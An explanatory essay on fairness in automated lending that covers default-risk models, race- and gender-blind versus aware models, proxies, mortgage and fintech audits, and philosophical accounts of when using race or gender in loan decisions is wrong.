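# The moral alignment problem in AI decision systems: race, gender and the automated loan decision

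## Loan decisions and the moral alignment problem

In an automated loan decision, software uses an applicant's data to grant or refuse credit and to set its price, with little or no human review. Lenders use such software for personal loans, car loans and mortgages. The software relies on a statistical model that estimates how likely each applicant is to default, or fail to repay the loan as agreed. Even when these estimates are accurate, using them can lead a lender to refuse one racial group much more often than another. Many people would call that unfair, while others would say the lender has only measured risk. The moral alignment problem in lending is how to decide which moral rules should constrain a system designed to predict repayment, and how to make the system follow them.

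Full automation is already common in some parts of the loan market. Upstart, an American company whose models serve more than 100 banks and credit unions, reported in February 2026 that more than 90% of its loans went through without intervention by its staff. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited another large US online platform where software alone handled both approval and pricing. Mortgage lenders mostly have software make a recommendation before a person makes the final decision.

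### From application to offer

Suppose a woman applies online for a three-year personal loan of $10,000. She states her income and job, and the lender fetches her credit file, which shows how long she has been borrowing, which payments she has missed, how much of her credit card limits she uses and how often she has recently applied for credit. Some lenders add less traditional data, and a model may use thousands of variables. These do not include her race or gender. Coots and colleagues note that outside the mortgage market, US law bars lenders from even collecting this information.

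The lender trained its model before she arrived, on records of past loans. Each record holds what the lender knew at the time of application and whether the borrower later defaulted. Training works by penalty. For every past loan the model produces an estimate, p, of the probability of default, and a common formula for the penalty is

penalty = −[ y · ln(p) + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p) ]

where y is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if the borrower repaid. An estimate of 5% for someone who repaid costs about 0.05. The same estimate for someone who defaulted costs 3.0, and an estimate of 40% for that defaulter would have cost only 0.92. The training procedure adjusts the model to push the average penalty over all the past loans as low as it can.

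These records don't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. As *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) points out, lenders therefore often train their models only on accepted applicants. They then apply the models to everyone who applies, including the kinds of people they used to reject.

For the new applicant the model returns a risk score, say 8%. The lender now needs a cut-off, the level of estimated risk at which it stops approving loans. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a deliberately crude bank that helps here: it earns the interest if the borrower repays and loses the whole loan if the borrower defaults. If the total interest is a share i of the loan, that bank's expected profit on each dollar lent is

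(1 − p) · i − p

which stays positive as long as p is below i / (1 + i). With total interest of 10%, the cut-off falls at about 9.1%. Our applicant, at 8%, brings an expected profit of $120 on her $10,000. Someone at 12% brings an expected loss of $320, and the bank says no.

Real lenders recover part of what defaulters owe, and many vary the interest rate as well as deciding whether to lend. The lender that Coots and colleagues studied estimated the share of each loan it would fail to collect and aimed for a return that rose with that share, so riskier borrowers paid higher rates. An error in the score therefore also hurts or helps people who get the loan, because it changes their rate.

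Such errors are common because default is hard to predict. Coots and colleagues built their own default model using the same variables as the lender, without race or gender. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the model ranked the defaulter as riskier about two times in three, compared with one in two for random guessing. Any cut-off on such a score will exclude many people who would have repaid, and it is fair to ask who they are.

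### Where a moral rule would come from

The penalty formula contains no term for race, gender or fairness. If using a pattern in the old records lowers the penalty, training will tend to build that pattern into the model, whatever its origin. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, gives the example of redlining, the past practice of refusing credit to whole neighbourhoods because of who lived there. A scoring model trained on data shaped by redlining might maximise the lender's overall profit while turning down creditworthy minority applicants.

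Sometimes the problem is bad prediction, and a better model fixes it. But better prediction cannot settle whether the lender may use an applicant's race when doing so would make the forecast more accurate, or whether a real difference in risk between two groups justifies refusing one of them twice as often. Those are questions about what the lender ought to do, and somebody has to answer them before an engineer can build the answers into the system.

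Automated loan decisions raise questions studied in the wider field of AI alignment, which examines how to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides the task into a technical part, how to encode values so that the system reliably respects them, and a normative part, which values to encode. He rejects the idea that a machine could skip the normative part by learning values from human behaviour, because people could be mistaken, so what they do or believe does not settle what they ought to do. A bank that trained its software to imitate past loan officers, for example, would still have to decide which officers deserved imitation.

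Much of the alignment literature concerns future systems far more capable than a credit model, but Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, explicitly connect alignment to credit decisions. They discuss biased algorithms used to allocate healthcare, education and credit, and call these systems' failure to match what society wants from them, including fairness, "social value misalignment". They add that technical work on alignment has mostly concerned one person giving instructions to one machine. A loan system affects many people who never instructed it and who disagree about what is fair.

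*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) builds its account on that last difficulty. LaCroix argues that nobody can call a system aligned without saying for whom, and that the same model may be well aligned for one party and misaligned for another. This applies closely to lending, where the lender wants profit at a tolerable risk, the applicant wants a fair hearing and a decent rate, and a regulator wants compliance with the law. LaCroix expects alignment to be comparatively easy for systems with a narrow objective and few stakeholders, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Credit models are a useful case because their objective is narrow but many people have a stake in their decisions, so much of the problem remains even when a model does what the lender asked.

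"Moral alignment problem" is a descriptive phrase here, not an established technical term. Even the more familiar "value alignment" has no agreed meaning, according to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), which also reports the complaint that talk of alignment helps developers evade accountability. The complaint deserves some weight in lending, where it would be easy to blame "the algorithm" for an objective and a cut-off that a company chose. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Kenya, uses "alignment" differently, to describe both how developers adapt scoring to the world and how borrowers adapt to the scoring. In that setting, an ordinary habit such as sharing a phone came to count as a sign of risk.

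### Rules about inputs and rules about outcomes

A protected characteristic is a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids or restricts discrimination. Nearly every dispute over automated lending involves two questions: whether the model may use protected characteristics as inputs, and whether its results must be similar across the groups they define.

Someone who answers no to the first question accepts an input rule, which leaves race and gender out of the decision. Someone who answers yes to the second accepts an outcome rule, which keeps rates of approval or mistaken refusal from differing too much between groups. US law has a rough counterpart to each. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that burdens one protected group more than another without adequate justification, so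 avoiding it demands less than equal results.

It is tempting to think that a lender who obeys the input rule will get the outcome rule more or less free. Suppose that 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and that a model which knows nothing about group membership puts 700 people from group A below the cut-off and 500 from group B. The lender has kept the input rule perfectly, and its approval rates are 70% and 50%. It could bring both to 60% by setting a stricter cut-off for A and a looser one for B, but then it would be deciding by group, and the input rule would be gone. (It might instead find another model, equally ignorant of group, with a smaller gap. How often that works is an empirical matter.)

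A model can also equalise approval rates while breaking the other rule. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group through one variable and penalises it through another, so that the effects cancel and the approval rates match. An auditor who compared only approval rates would find nothing wrong.

Such gaps can arise from differences in base rates and from proxies. A group's base rate is the share of all its members who would repay a loan. Where base rates differ, an accurate model will usually approve the groups at different rates, and the difference in base rates may result from earlier discrimination in jobs, schooling or housing. Lenders can only estimate base rates, because they never see whether the people they refuse would have repaid. A proxy is a permitted input that carries information about a protected characteristic, as a postcode does in a segregated city. Removing race from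 the data leaves its proxies in place, and richer data tend to contain more of them. The International Monetary Fund's *“Datafied” lending* (2021) raises this concern about social media records in particular.

### Nine million mortgage applications

The best recent evidence on the size of approval gaps, and on how much of them comes from lenders treating similar people differently, is from US mortgages. Official mortgage records include the applicant's race, unlike those for most other lending. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025), published in the *Journal of Finance*, examines these gaps, and the working paper (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) gives more detail.

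The study used confidential data that lenders must report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Since 2018 these reports have included the applicant's credit score, debt payments relative to income, and loan size relative to the value of the home. The sample covers nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019 for standard 30-year fixed-rate loans.

The setting is useful because each application was assessed twice. Underwriting software from a government-related mortgage institution, such as Fannie Mae, first recommended approval or denial. This software is not allowed to consider race, ethnicity or neighbourhood. An underwriter at the lender then made the final decision and could overrule the recommendation.

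Lenders refused 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants, a gap of 9.1 percentage points before rounding. Bhutta and colleagues then ran regressions that, in effect, compare people with similar applications. They first controlled for the software's recommendation, then added narrow bands of credit score, debt and loan-to-value ratio, along with income, loan amount, county, month and lender.

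| Extra refusals relative to White applicants, in percentage points | No adjustment | Same software recommendation | Recorded risk factors and lender as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 9.1 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Hispanic applicants | 2.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Asian applicants | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

So more than three-quarters of the Black–White gap disappears. A well-known study by Alicia Munnell and colleagues, which used similarly detailed records from the early 1990s, found that a gap of about 8 points remained for Black and Hispanic applicants after its adjustments.

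Bhutta and colleagues think the remaining 2 points overstate discrimination. After the same adjustments, the software itself still recommended against Black applicants 1.5 points more often. Since it could not take race into account, it must have been picking up risk factors missing from the data, such as cash reserves. Bhutta and colleagues also measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was towards White applicants. The strictest lenders had the largest unexplained gaps for Black applicants (a correlation of 0.63), and the most lenient had gaps close to zero. One would expect this pattern if the gaps came from tough standards on unrecorded factors, applied to everybody. Uneven treatment could also produce it, because a lender that overrules the software more often has more occasions to do so unevenly. However, the unexplained gap for Black applicants was 1.9 points larger at online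 "fintech" lenders, where there is the least opportunity for face-to-face prejudice, which counts against that explanation.

The study explicitly limits itself to disparate treatment in the approval decision and does not test for disparate impact. It also excludes applications that never went through the software; with those included, the unadjusted Black–White gap is nearly 12 points. In survey data from the same paper, Black borrowers reported more delayed closings and more repeated paperwork than comparable White borrowers, which is unequal treatment that approval rates would not capture.

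The software satisfied the input rule, yet it recommended against 14% of Black applicants and 5% of White applicants, a gap of 9 percentage points. Black applicants had an average credit score of 685, against 726 for White applicants, and were borrowing more relative to their incomes and the value of their homes. Someone who cares only about inputs would need to explain at most about 2 of the 9 points, while someone who cares about outcomes would need to explain all 9 and would ask why the credit scores differ and whether every standard the lenders applied was necessary. Bhutta and colleagues note that lenders often set stricter standards than the software does. The stricter lenders' loans performed better, but the government carries most of the credit risk on these mortgages, so the extra strictness may not be entirely justified, even where lenders apply it equally to every applicant.

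## What happens when race and gender are left out of the model

A blind model does not receive protected characteristics as inputs, while an aware model does. The mortgage software in the study by Bhutta and colleagues was blind but still recommended against Black applicants far more often than White ones. How blindness changes the risk estimates depends on the remaining inputs. If those inputs reveal an applicant's race or gender, the model can behave much as an aware model would. If they don't, and the groups still differ in risk, the model's risk estimates will be wrong for both groups.

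### Why an accurate model would use race or gender

Economists call it statistical discrimination when a decision-maker uses a group trait to estimate something they cannot observe. Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed the idea in the early 1970s. *The Input Fallacy* (Gillis 2022) applies it to credit, using wealth as an example. Lenders typically don't know an applicant's wealth, but wealth affects default and is correlated with race. Race therefore helps predict default even if it has no effect of its own. A lender might likewise expect discrimination at work to limit a woman's future income.

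A lender can discriminate in this way without anyone there disliking any group. Economists call discrimination that comes from dislike "taste-based". Morse and Pence (2020), in *Technological Innovation and Discrimination in Household Finance*, conclude that replacing human discretion with algorithms reduces taste-based discrimination, but that statistical discrimination can become easier because algorithms are opaque and complex. One advantage of software is that a model trained on good data will give weight to race only if race improves the forecast, while a loan officer can hold a false belief about a group for years.

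Some traits may bear on default more directly. Age, for example, affects future earnings. Gillis points out that if race predicts default only because the lender cannot see wealth, good data on wealth would make race redundant. If age itself changes the risk, however, richer data mostly make it easier for a model to infer age from other inputs.

### How much the other inputs reveal

Gillis tested this on 1990 Boston mortgage applications that Munnell and colleagues had analysed. The data had more than 40 variables for each applicant, most of them traditional. Gillis removed age and trained a model to predict from the remaining variables whether each applicant was older or younger than the local median, then did the same for marital status. The models were scored by area under the curve (AUC), which for age is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen older applicant above a randomly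 chosen younger one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The models scored 0.84 for age and 0.9 for marital status. A lender with data on shopping or phone use could probably predict these traits more accurately.

Gillis compared how well the mortgage variables and the census version of zip codes, the standard example of a proxy, predicted race. At nearly every threshold, the mortgage variables identified Black borrowers more accurately, so a lender who removed only the zip code would keep the stronger predictors.

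Auditors reconstruct race on purpose. Where lenders may not record it, anyone checking for discrimination has to infer it, usually by a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. The method starts with the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to each racial group. It then adjusts for the address:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are White, and the applicant's neighbourhood is home to 4 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 White Americans. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures for each group gives products in the ratio 4 to 1, so the method gives an 80% probability that the applicant is Black, up from 50% based on the surname alone.

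A model trained to predict default may have information about race in its inputs, but it will use that information only if it helps to predict default. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) state that models with enough data will find proxies for a missing trait when the trait has predictive power that permitted data cannot capture more directly. In that case, they argue, removing the obvious proxies makes the model rely on less intuitive ones.

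In *Big Data and Discrimination*, Gillis and Spiess (2019) trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on 2,000 simulated borrowers with about 50 variables each, based on Boston records. They then used it to predict default for 2,000 other simulated borrowers. When the model included race, its predictions differed for White, Black and Hispanic borrowers. When they removed race, much of the difference remained. When they also removed the ten variables most correlated with race, the gap shrank but persisted. Those variables included education level and property type, according to an interview with Spiess by Savchuk (2019), in *Big Data and Racial Bias*.

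The Boston records do not show who defaulted, so Gillis and Spiess simulated the defaults. In their simulation, race has no effect once the other variables are counted, so reconstructing race from those variables would not have improved the predictions. The gap came from real differences between the groups in the other variables, and it would have been there even if the model had been unable to tell the groups apart. The experiment is therefore good evidence that deleting inputs is a poor way to close gaps in outcomes, but weak evidence about whether algorithms reconstruct race from the inputs that remain.

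Whether a lender could also ban every proxy depends on what counts as one. If any input highly correlated with race is a proxy, the ban could remove many of the basic inputs to credit pricing. A narrower definition covers only inputs that predict default solely by standing in for race, but applying it requires knowing what causes default, and Gillis observes that nobody has a reliable model of that. Even a zip code carries information beyond race, such as local house prices.

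*Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*, by Bartlett and colleagues, proposes screening inputs one at a time with an Input Accountability Test. The lender splits each input statistically into a part that predicts creditworthiness and a remainder. If the remainder correlates with a protected characteristic, the lender drops the input. A lender could run the test before using the model on anyone. Gillis replies that even traditional inputs might fail it, which could end individual pricing. Testing inputs separately can also miss proxies that work in combination, as the surname and address do above. If lenders instead fall back on a short list of traditional inputs, people without a credit history stay shut out. In 2010, about 11% of American adults had no credit history.

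### Wrong about both groups

Suppose 500 women and 500 men apply with the same income and the same answers to every other question the lender may ask. Of the women, 6% would default, and of the men, 10%. An aware model would return those two figures. A blind model has no way to separate the applicants, so it gives all of them the same estimate, and the estimate with the lowest training penalty is the average:

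(500 × 6% + 500 × 10%) / 1,000 = 8%

If the cut-off is 7%, the lender refuses all 1,000 people, including 500 women who qualify. If it is 9%, the lender accepts all 1,000, including 500 men who don't qualify.

If the lender varies the interest rate instead, an error in the estimated risk makes the rate too high or too low. The crude bank from the previous section, which loses the whole loan when a borrower defaults, breaks even when total interest is p / (1 − p) of the loan, where p is the probability of default. At an estimated risk of 8%, that is 8.7%. At the borrowers' actual risk, it would be 6.4% for the women and 11.1% for the men. On a $10,000 loan, each woman pays about $230 more than her risk warrants, and each man about $240 less.

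The blind model is exactly right on average. Its error for each group equals the difference in risk multiplied by the other group's share of the applicants, which here is 4 points times one half, or 2 points. With 900 men and 100 women, the estimate would be 9.6%, which is 0.4 points too low for the men and 3.6 points too high for the women. The smaller group gets the larger error, but that error barely affects the model's overall accuracy because the group is small.

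In the example with equal groups, suppose the lender also asks about occupation. 400 of the women and 100 of the men work in offices, and office work makes no difference to default among women or among men. Occupation still helps the model predict default, because most office workers are women: office workers default at 6.8% and everyone else at 9.2%. With the 7% cut-off, the lender now approves 400 women who qualify and 100 men who don't, and still rejects the other 100 women, who also qualify.

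Occupation partly reconstructs gender, so including it brings the model's decisions closer to those of an aware model. This creates a problem for a lender who wants to follow the input rule strictly, because removing occupation makes the model more thoroughly blind but also leads it to refuse 400 more women who qualify.

Women lose in this example because the blind model groups them with riskier applicants. Leaving out race or gender can also hurt a group that is no riskier than others, if one of the inputs measures its members inaccurately. Gillis describes a case in which ability is spread equally across racial groups and people with more ability default less. The lender sees only whether an applicant went to college, and colleges have discriminated against minority applicants.

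A hypothetical lender has 1,000 White and 1,000 minority applicants. In each group, half have high ability and default at 4%, and half have low ability and default at 12%, so both groups default at 8% overall. All the high-ability White applicants went to college, but only half of the high-ability minority applicants did, and no low-ability applicants did. A race-blind model gives everyone without college the same estimated default rate, 10.4%, although the actual rate is 12% for White applicants without college and 9.3% for minority applicants without college. As a result, it predicts an average default rate of 7.2% for White applicants and 8.8% for minority applicants, even though the two groups default at the same rate. A race-aware model would predict an average of 8% for both, because it would treat the lack of a degree as a weaker sign of risk for minority applicants.

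Credit scores may have a similar weakness. Blattner and Nelson (2021) found in *How Costly is Noise?* that widely used scores are statistically noisier indicators of default risk for groups that US credit markets have historically under-served. Gillis and Spiess suggest that a model that includes group membership could give such a score less weight for those groups. Leaving out race and gender could therefore plausibly harm minority borrowers or help them, and only data from actual lenders can settle which it does.

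### An audit of 79,251 loans

Coots and colleagues had unusually detailed data on one such lender, the online platform introduced in the previous section. The data included every variable that the platform's risk model used, along with monthly repayments on 79,251 three-year personal loans made in 2019. The researchers used a test proposed by the economist Gary Becker to check whether the platform had priced the loans fairly given each group's risk.

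Becker's test compares the profits on loans to different groups. A lender that judges risk accurately will charge riskier borrowers enough to cover the extra losses, so each group's loans should earn about the same. If one group's loans earn more, its members have paid too much for their risk. Coots and colleagues measured profit by the annualised internal rate of return, the yearly interest rate at which the repayments are worth the amount lent.

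Comparing default rates would be simpler but could mislead. Suppose a lender estimates everyone's risk perfectly and lends to anyone whose chance of default is below 10%. Successful applicants from one group might average 3% and those from another 8%. The second group would default far more often, so the lender could appear to have held it to a looser standard, even though the cut-off was the same for everybody. Statisticians call this problem inframarginality. A group's average depends on people well below the cut-off, while unfair treatment would show up among people close to it. Comparing returns largely avoids the problem, because the interest rate should already reflect each borrower's risk.

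| Borrowers | Default rate | Average yearly rate charged | Return to the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 13.4% | 20.2% | 7.7% |
| White | 10.7% | 19.4% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Hispanic | 12.4% | 20.3% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Asian | 10.6% | 19.1% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Men | 11.8% | 19.7% | 8.3% |
| Women | 10.5% | 19.6% | 9.1% |

Women defaulted less often than men and paid almost the same rate, so their loans earned more. Black borrowers paid higher rates than White borrowers, but not high enough to cover the higher losses on their loans. The platform's pricing therefore favoured men over women, and Black borrowers over the other racial groups, relative to risk.

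Coots and colleagues considered other explanations for the low returns. A cautious lender wants a higher return on riskier loans, so a low return could mean that a group was safe. But the platform's profit targets were among the highest for Black borrowers and for men, which makes the low returns harder to explain. These borrowers might also have shopped around more and accepted only good offers. But the gaps remained when the team used a separate set of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023 to estimate what returns would have been if every approved applicant had taken the loan first requested.

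The platform withheld its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues examined their own model, which left out race and gender. Its estimates of default risk matched actual default rates for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers and for men, but were clearly too low for Black borrowers and slightly too high for women. The platform's score probably had the same errors, because among borrowers charged the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men.

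They then trained an aware model, and the errors disappeared. Yet the two models had almost the same AUC, the usual measure of accuracy. The blind model scored 0.665 and the aware model 0.667, with overlapping margins of error. A data scientist comparing only their AUCs would have had no reason to prefer either.

Switching to the aware model would barely improve overall accuracy, but it would matter a good deal to some applicants because it would shift loans between groups. The approval rate would fall by about 3 percentage points for Black applicants and half a point for men, and rise by about 1.5 points for women and 1 point for the other racial groups. Average interest rates would rise by 0.8 percentage points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men. AUC hardly changes because it averages over all pairs of defaulters and repayers. Raising the estimated default risk of a tenth of the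 borrowers by a point or two changes the order of relatively few pairs, but it pushes those in that tenth who were just below the cut-off over it.

Gillis expects that richer data could eventually erase the difference between blind and aware models through reconstruction. The audit found that this had not happened at the platform, where a blind model with all of the platform's variables still misjudged Black borrowers and women. Lenders' efforts to remove proxies may be part of the reason.

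These numbers are less certain because the platform inferred race from surnames and addresses, and gender from first names. It could not assign a race to about 15% of the borrowers or a gender to 17%. Coots and colleagues cite research suggesting that inferred race can make racial disparities look smaller than they are. Someone given a 90% probability of being Black is also likely to live in a largely Black neighbourhood, so some of what the aware model learned about race might reflect local job markets or house prices instead.

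The profit test can also miss discrimination, because a lender could turn away qualified minority applicants at random, offer fair terms to the rest, and still pass. The evidence here comes from a single lender, although Coots and colleagues cite other research in which consumer credit scores understated the risk of Black borrowers and, in subprime lending, overstated the risk of women.

They do not claim to know why the blind model erred. They suggest that borrowers with the same income and credit record may differ in whether they have family or friends who can help in a bad month, which no application form records. Whatever the cause, the findings challenge the assumptions that ignoring race must hurt Black applicants and that ignoring gender protects women. Whether the lender should be allowed to use race and gender to correct the errors is a separate, moral question.

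### More flexible models, and larger effects for women

Lenders used to rely on simpler statistics such as logistic regression, which gives each input a fixed weight. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) asked who gains when lenders switch to machine learning. The switch could shift credit between groups either by reconstructing an excluded trait, which they call triangulation, or through the model's greater flexibility. To see how flexibility matters, suppose the default rate rises slowly as income falls, then sharply below $30,000. A simple model understates the risk of the poorest applicants because it misses the sharp rise, while a flexible model captures the rise. Any group with many members below $30,000 will then get worse scores on average, even if nothing in the data identifies the group.

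Fuster and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on about 10 million US mortgages made between 2009 and 2013, as they explain in a column for VoxEU. Black and Hispanic borrowers were disproportionately less likely to gain from machine learning, according to Goldsmith-Pinkham's summary. The researchers found that approvals would probably rise in every group, but that average prices could go up for Black and Hispanic borrowers.

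Results for gender look different. *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues, 2022) uses public data from a global fintech lender to simulate lending under different legal regimes. Machine-learning models discriminated less against women than logistic regression did, and were more accurate and profitable. Banning the use of gender, as the United States does for such loans, substantially increased discrimination and slightly reduced profit.

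Smith School of Business' *AI Bias*, a summary of the research, reports that in a simulation using data on more than 300,000 borrowers, letting the lender use gender would cut women's rejection rate by 30 to 50% and leave men's unchanged. At a lender that rejects one woman in five, that would raise women's approval rate by 6 to 10 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points in the audit by Coots and colleagues. Both studies find that excluding gender hurts women, but each uses data from a single company, and the gap between their results is a good reason not to treat either figure as typical.

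In an interview with Ivey Business School, Kelley gave an explanation similar to the example of the 900 men and 100 women. Women in the data were better credit risks but also the minority, and without gender the model could not correctly separate some of them from men. In machine learning, lenders also build and select inputs partly by how well they predict, and some inputs are informative only in combination with gender. Kelley and colleagues found that removing gender changes which inputs are selected, and the final model can lose information that would have helped women.

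A lender could comply with the ban and never discover any of this. In 2019 a woman complained that Apple Card had refused to raise her credit limit and had given her husband a limit 20 times higher, although her credit record was better. According to INSEAD Knowledge, New York's financial regulator found no violation of fair lending law because the company had not used gender data in developing its algorithms. Leaving gender out of the inputs doesn't rule out that the model underrated women in general, though one couple's credit limits can't show whether it did.

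Kelley and colleagues also found that discrimination fell when they rebalanced the training data so that men no longer dominated it, or took gender into account when choosing the model's settings. The losses in accuracy and profit varied. Estimating each applicant's gender from other information reduced discrimination further, with almost no loss of accuracy and a slight gain in profit. A lender using this method would deliberately infer gender to help applicants whom the gender-blind model had underrated.

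## Whether it is wrong to use race or gender in a loan decision

A lender that discovers the errors Coots and colleagues found can correct them by adding gender and race to its model. It would then charge women less, because the blind model overestimated their risk, and Black borrowers more, because the blind model underestimated theirs. Statistically, the two corrections are the same, but plenty of people would welcome charging women less and object to charging Black borrowers more. Philosophers disagree about whether either correction is wrong, and about why.

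The extra cost is modest for people who get a loan. On a three-year loan of $10,000, the aware model in the audit would have cost the average Black borrower about $4 more a month, or nearly $150 over the three years, and the average man about $55 more over the same period. Being refused a loan matters more, and the aware model would also have turned down more Black applicants.

### The case for using them

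When a lender ignores a trait that helps predict default, somebody still pays for the risk. In the earlier example of 500 women and 500 men, the women overpaid and the men underpaid, so the women subsidised the men without being asked. With race, the cost falls on other borrowers or the lender's investors, and some Black applicants get loans they are more likely to default on than the lender realises.

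Another question is who should pay for past injustice. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) reports the argument that reparations should address it. On this view, nobody should force decision-makers to ignore accurate statistics, even when the statistics result from that injustice.

The argument that using gender avoids charging people for risks they do not pose is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that each applicant has one true risk for the model to find. The 6% in the example is only the default rate among women who gave the same answers. If the lender also asked about savings, it might find that half of these women default at a rate of 3% and half at 9%. Likewise, some of the men in the 10% group are as safe as any of the women, and the aware model charges them more than the blind one did. Using gender makes prices fit risk better on average, which is worth something,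 but it doesn't give each person the price they deserve.

The case also assumes that prices should reflect risk. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, describes Amy, a victim of domestic abuse who wants life insurance. Abused women are more likely to be killed, so an accurate premium for Amy is high. Nobody in this dispute doubts the statistics, but Hellman thinks the insurer should not charge Amy more, and she notes that many US states have passed laws against doing so. If it is wrong to charge Amy more, accuracy alone can't make a price fair.

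### Individuals and unchosen traits

The safe man in the 10% group could complain that the lender has judged him on the basis of other men. Hinsch gives a similar example from employment in *Differences That Make a Difference*. If more women than men leave promising careers for family reasons, an employer may hesitate to promote women, which seems unfair to an ambitious woman who never considered leaving. According to one popular account of discrimination, judging people like her by even an accurate generalisation wrongs them, because it fails to treat them as individuals.

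Taken literally, the view that discrimination is wrong because it fails to treat people as individuals would make every credit model wrong. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) points out that such systems fail to do this by design. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, among others, concludes that this failure can't be what makes discrimination wrong. People generalise about smokers, for instance, without provoking the same objection. A lender also generalises when it counts a missed card payment against someone, since many people who miss a payment go on to repay their loans. A model that leaves out gender still judges a woman by everyone who filled in the form as she did, including men, so adding gender would describe her slightly more precisely.

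Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, keeps the requirement to treat people as individuals but interprets it as a way of respecting their autonomy, which is compatible with generalising about them. A lender would presumably fail this test if it let race or gender override what an applicant had done with her own money, such as paying every bill on time for ten years. A model that uses gender as one of forty inputs need not fail it. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, Eidelson argues that racial inferences need not be disrespectful and that respect can even require them. His account therefore seems to allow both corrections, provided that the lender gives proper weight to each applicant's own record.

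Many people will think Eidelson's account allows too much, because a surcharge on Black borrowers looks troubling even when the lender has studied their files closely. Eidelson can agree, because he thinks some discrimination is objectionable for reasons that have little to do with disrespect for the person refused.

A narrower objection is that it is wrong to use race and gender because nobody chooses them. Mougan and Brand (2023), in *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment*, base it on Kant's principle that we must always treat people as ends and never merely as means. They allow that a bank may use applicants to make money, since applicants consent to the deal. But they argue that the bank must also consider the whole person, and that its predictions should not depend on factors fixed at birth. Read strictly, this requirement about predictions forbids both corrections.

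But people don't choose much of what ends up in a credit file. A borrower may have missed payments because her employer closed or because her parents had no savings to lend her. People can change their religion or marital status, yet US credit law protects both. Mougan and Brand's own example doesn't fit the principle well either. They describe a Black couple in North Carolina with high credit scores, six-figure incomes and substantial savings, whose mortgage application failed because one of them was a contract worker, which isn't a trait fixed at birth. The lender seems to have let one fact outweigh an otherwise strong application, which is closer to Eidelson's complaint.

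One could defend the narrower objection by appealing to incentives. If the price of a loan depends on late payments, a borrower can respond by paying on time, but she cannot do anything similar if it depends on her gender. This difference is real, but it gives little support to the blind model, because a woman can also do nothing about being averaged with men.

### What a price expresses

A state refuses to license drivers under 16, and a company avoids hiring women between the ages of 20 and 40. Both distinguish among people by personal traits, but hardly anyone objects to the first. Hellman, in *When is Discrimination Wrong?*, uses pairs like this to argue that such distinctions are wrong when they demean any of the people involved. *How I Would have been Differently Treated* gives her two conditions for an act to demean someone. The act must express, by the society's conventions, that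 the person is less worthy of concern than others, and whoever performs it must have power over that person or a higher status.

A bank has power over the people who apply to it, so both corrections meet the second condition, but only the racial one meets the first. A discount for women implies that men are worse risks, but this is not an insult because there is no long history of treating men as unworthy of credit. A surcharge on Black borrowers follows decades of redlining, so people could reasonably take it to mean that lenders still regard Black customers as second-class. The account therefore allows the gender correction and forbids the racial one.

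One objection is that a number inside a model can't demean an applicant who sees only an interest rate. Hellman can answer that the practice demeans people through its social meaning, whether or not a particular applicant learns of it. It is harder for her to answer the objection that social meanings change. If lenders announced that they used race to correct errors in both directions, and published the results, people might eventually find the surcharge no more insulting than a higher insurance premium on a flood plain. That seems optimistic, but if it happened, Hellman's account would no longer give any reason against the surcharge.

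### Compounding injustice

Hellman's second theory concerns where a risk comes from. *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* first set out this duty, and her later paper applies it to large datasets. A lender compounds an injustice when it takes the injustice, or its immediate effects, as a reason for acting and so makes the harm worse or more lasting.

In her lending example, a man called Darnell earns less than he should because employers have discriminated against him. A lender knows that judging applicants by income shuts out many Black borrowers, so it uses machine learning to find other predictors. It settles on credit history, health and marital status. But low pay may have damaged Darnell's credit history, the stress of discrimination may have damaged his health, and men on low pay are less likely to marry. The lender has replaced one effect of the injustice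 with three others. All of its data about Darnell can be correct, so cleaning the data would not solve the problem.

This theory also treats the two corrections differently. If the risk that the blind model missed among Black borrowers comes from having relatives with less to spare, and past discrimination is the reason, then a lender that adds race to the model is charging people for that discrimination. Men would pay more after the gender correction, but it is hard to name an injustice that made them default more often. (If women were the riskier group because employers underpaid them, a surcharge on women would be the compounding case, and that is the example Hellman uses.)

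An obvious objection is that the theory would also bar lenders from using income. Hellman accepts that counting income can compound injustice, but she claims only that this is a reason against a decision. Other reasons can outweigh it, and lenders have a good reason to care whether people can repay. She concedes that her principle may help only applicants who fall just short of the cut-off. Her reply answers the objection, but the principle can't explain why lenders may use income and not race, since it applies to both. Hellman explains the difference with her first theory, arguing that explicit classification by race or sex is more likely to demean.

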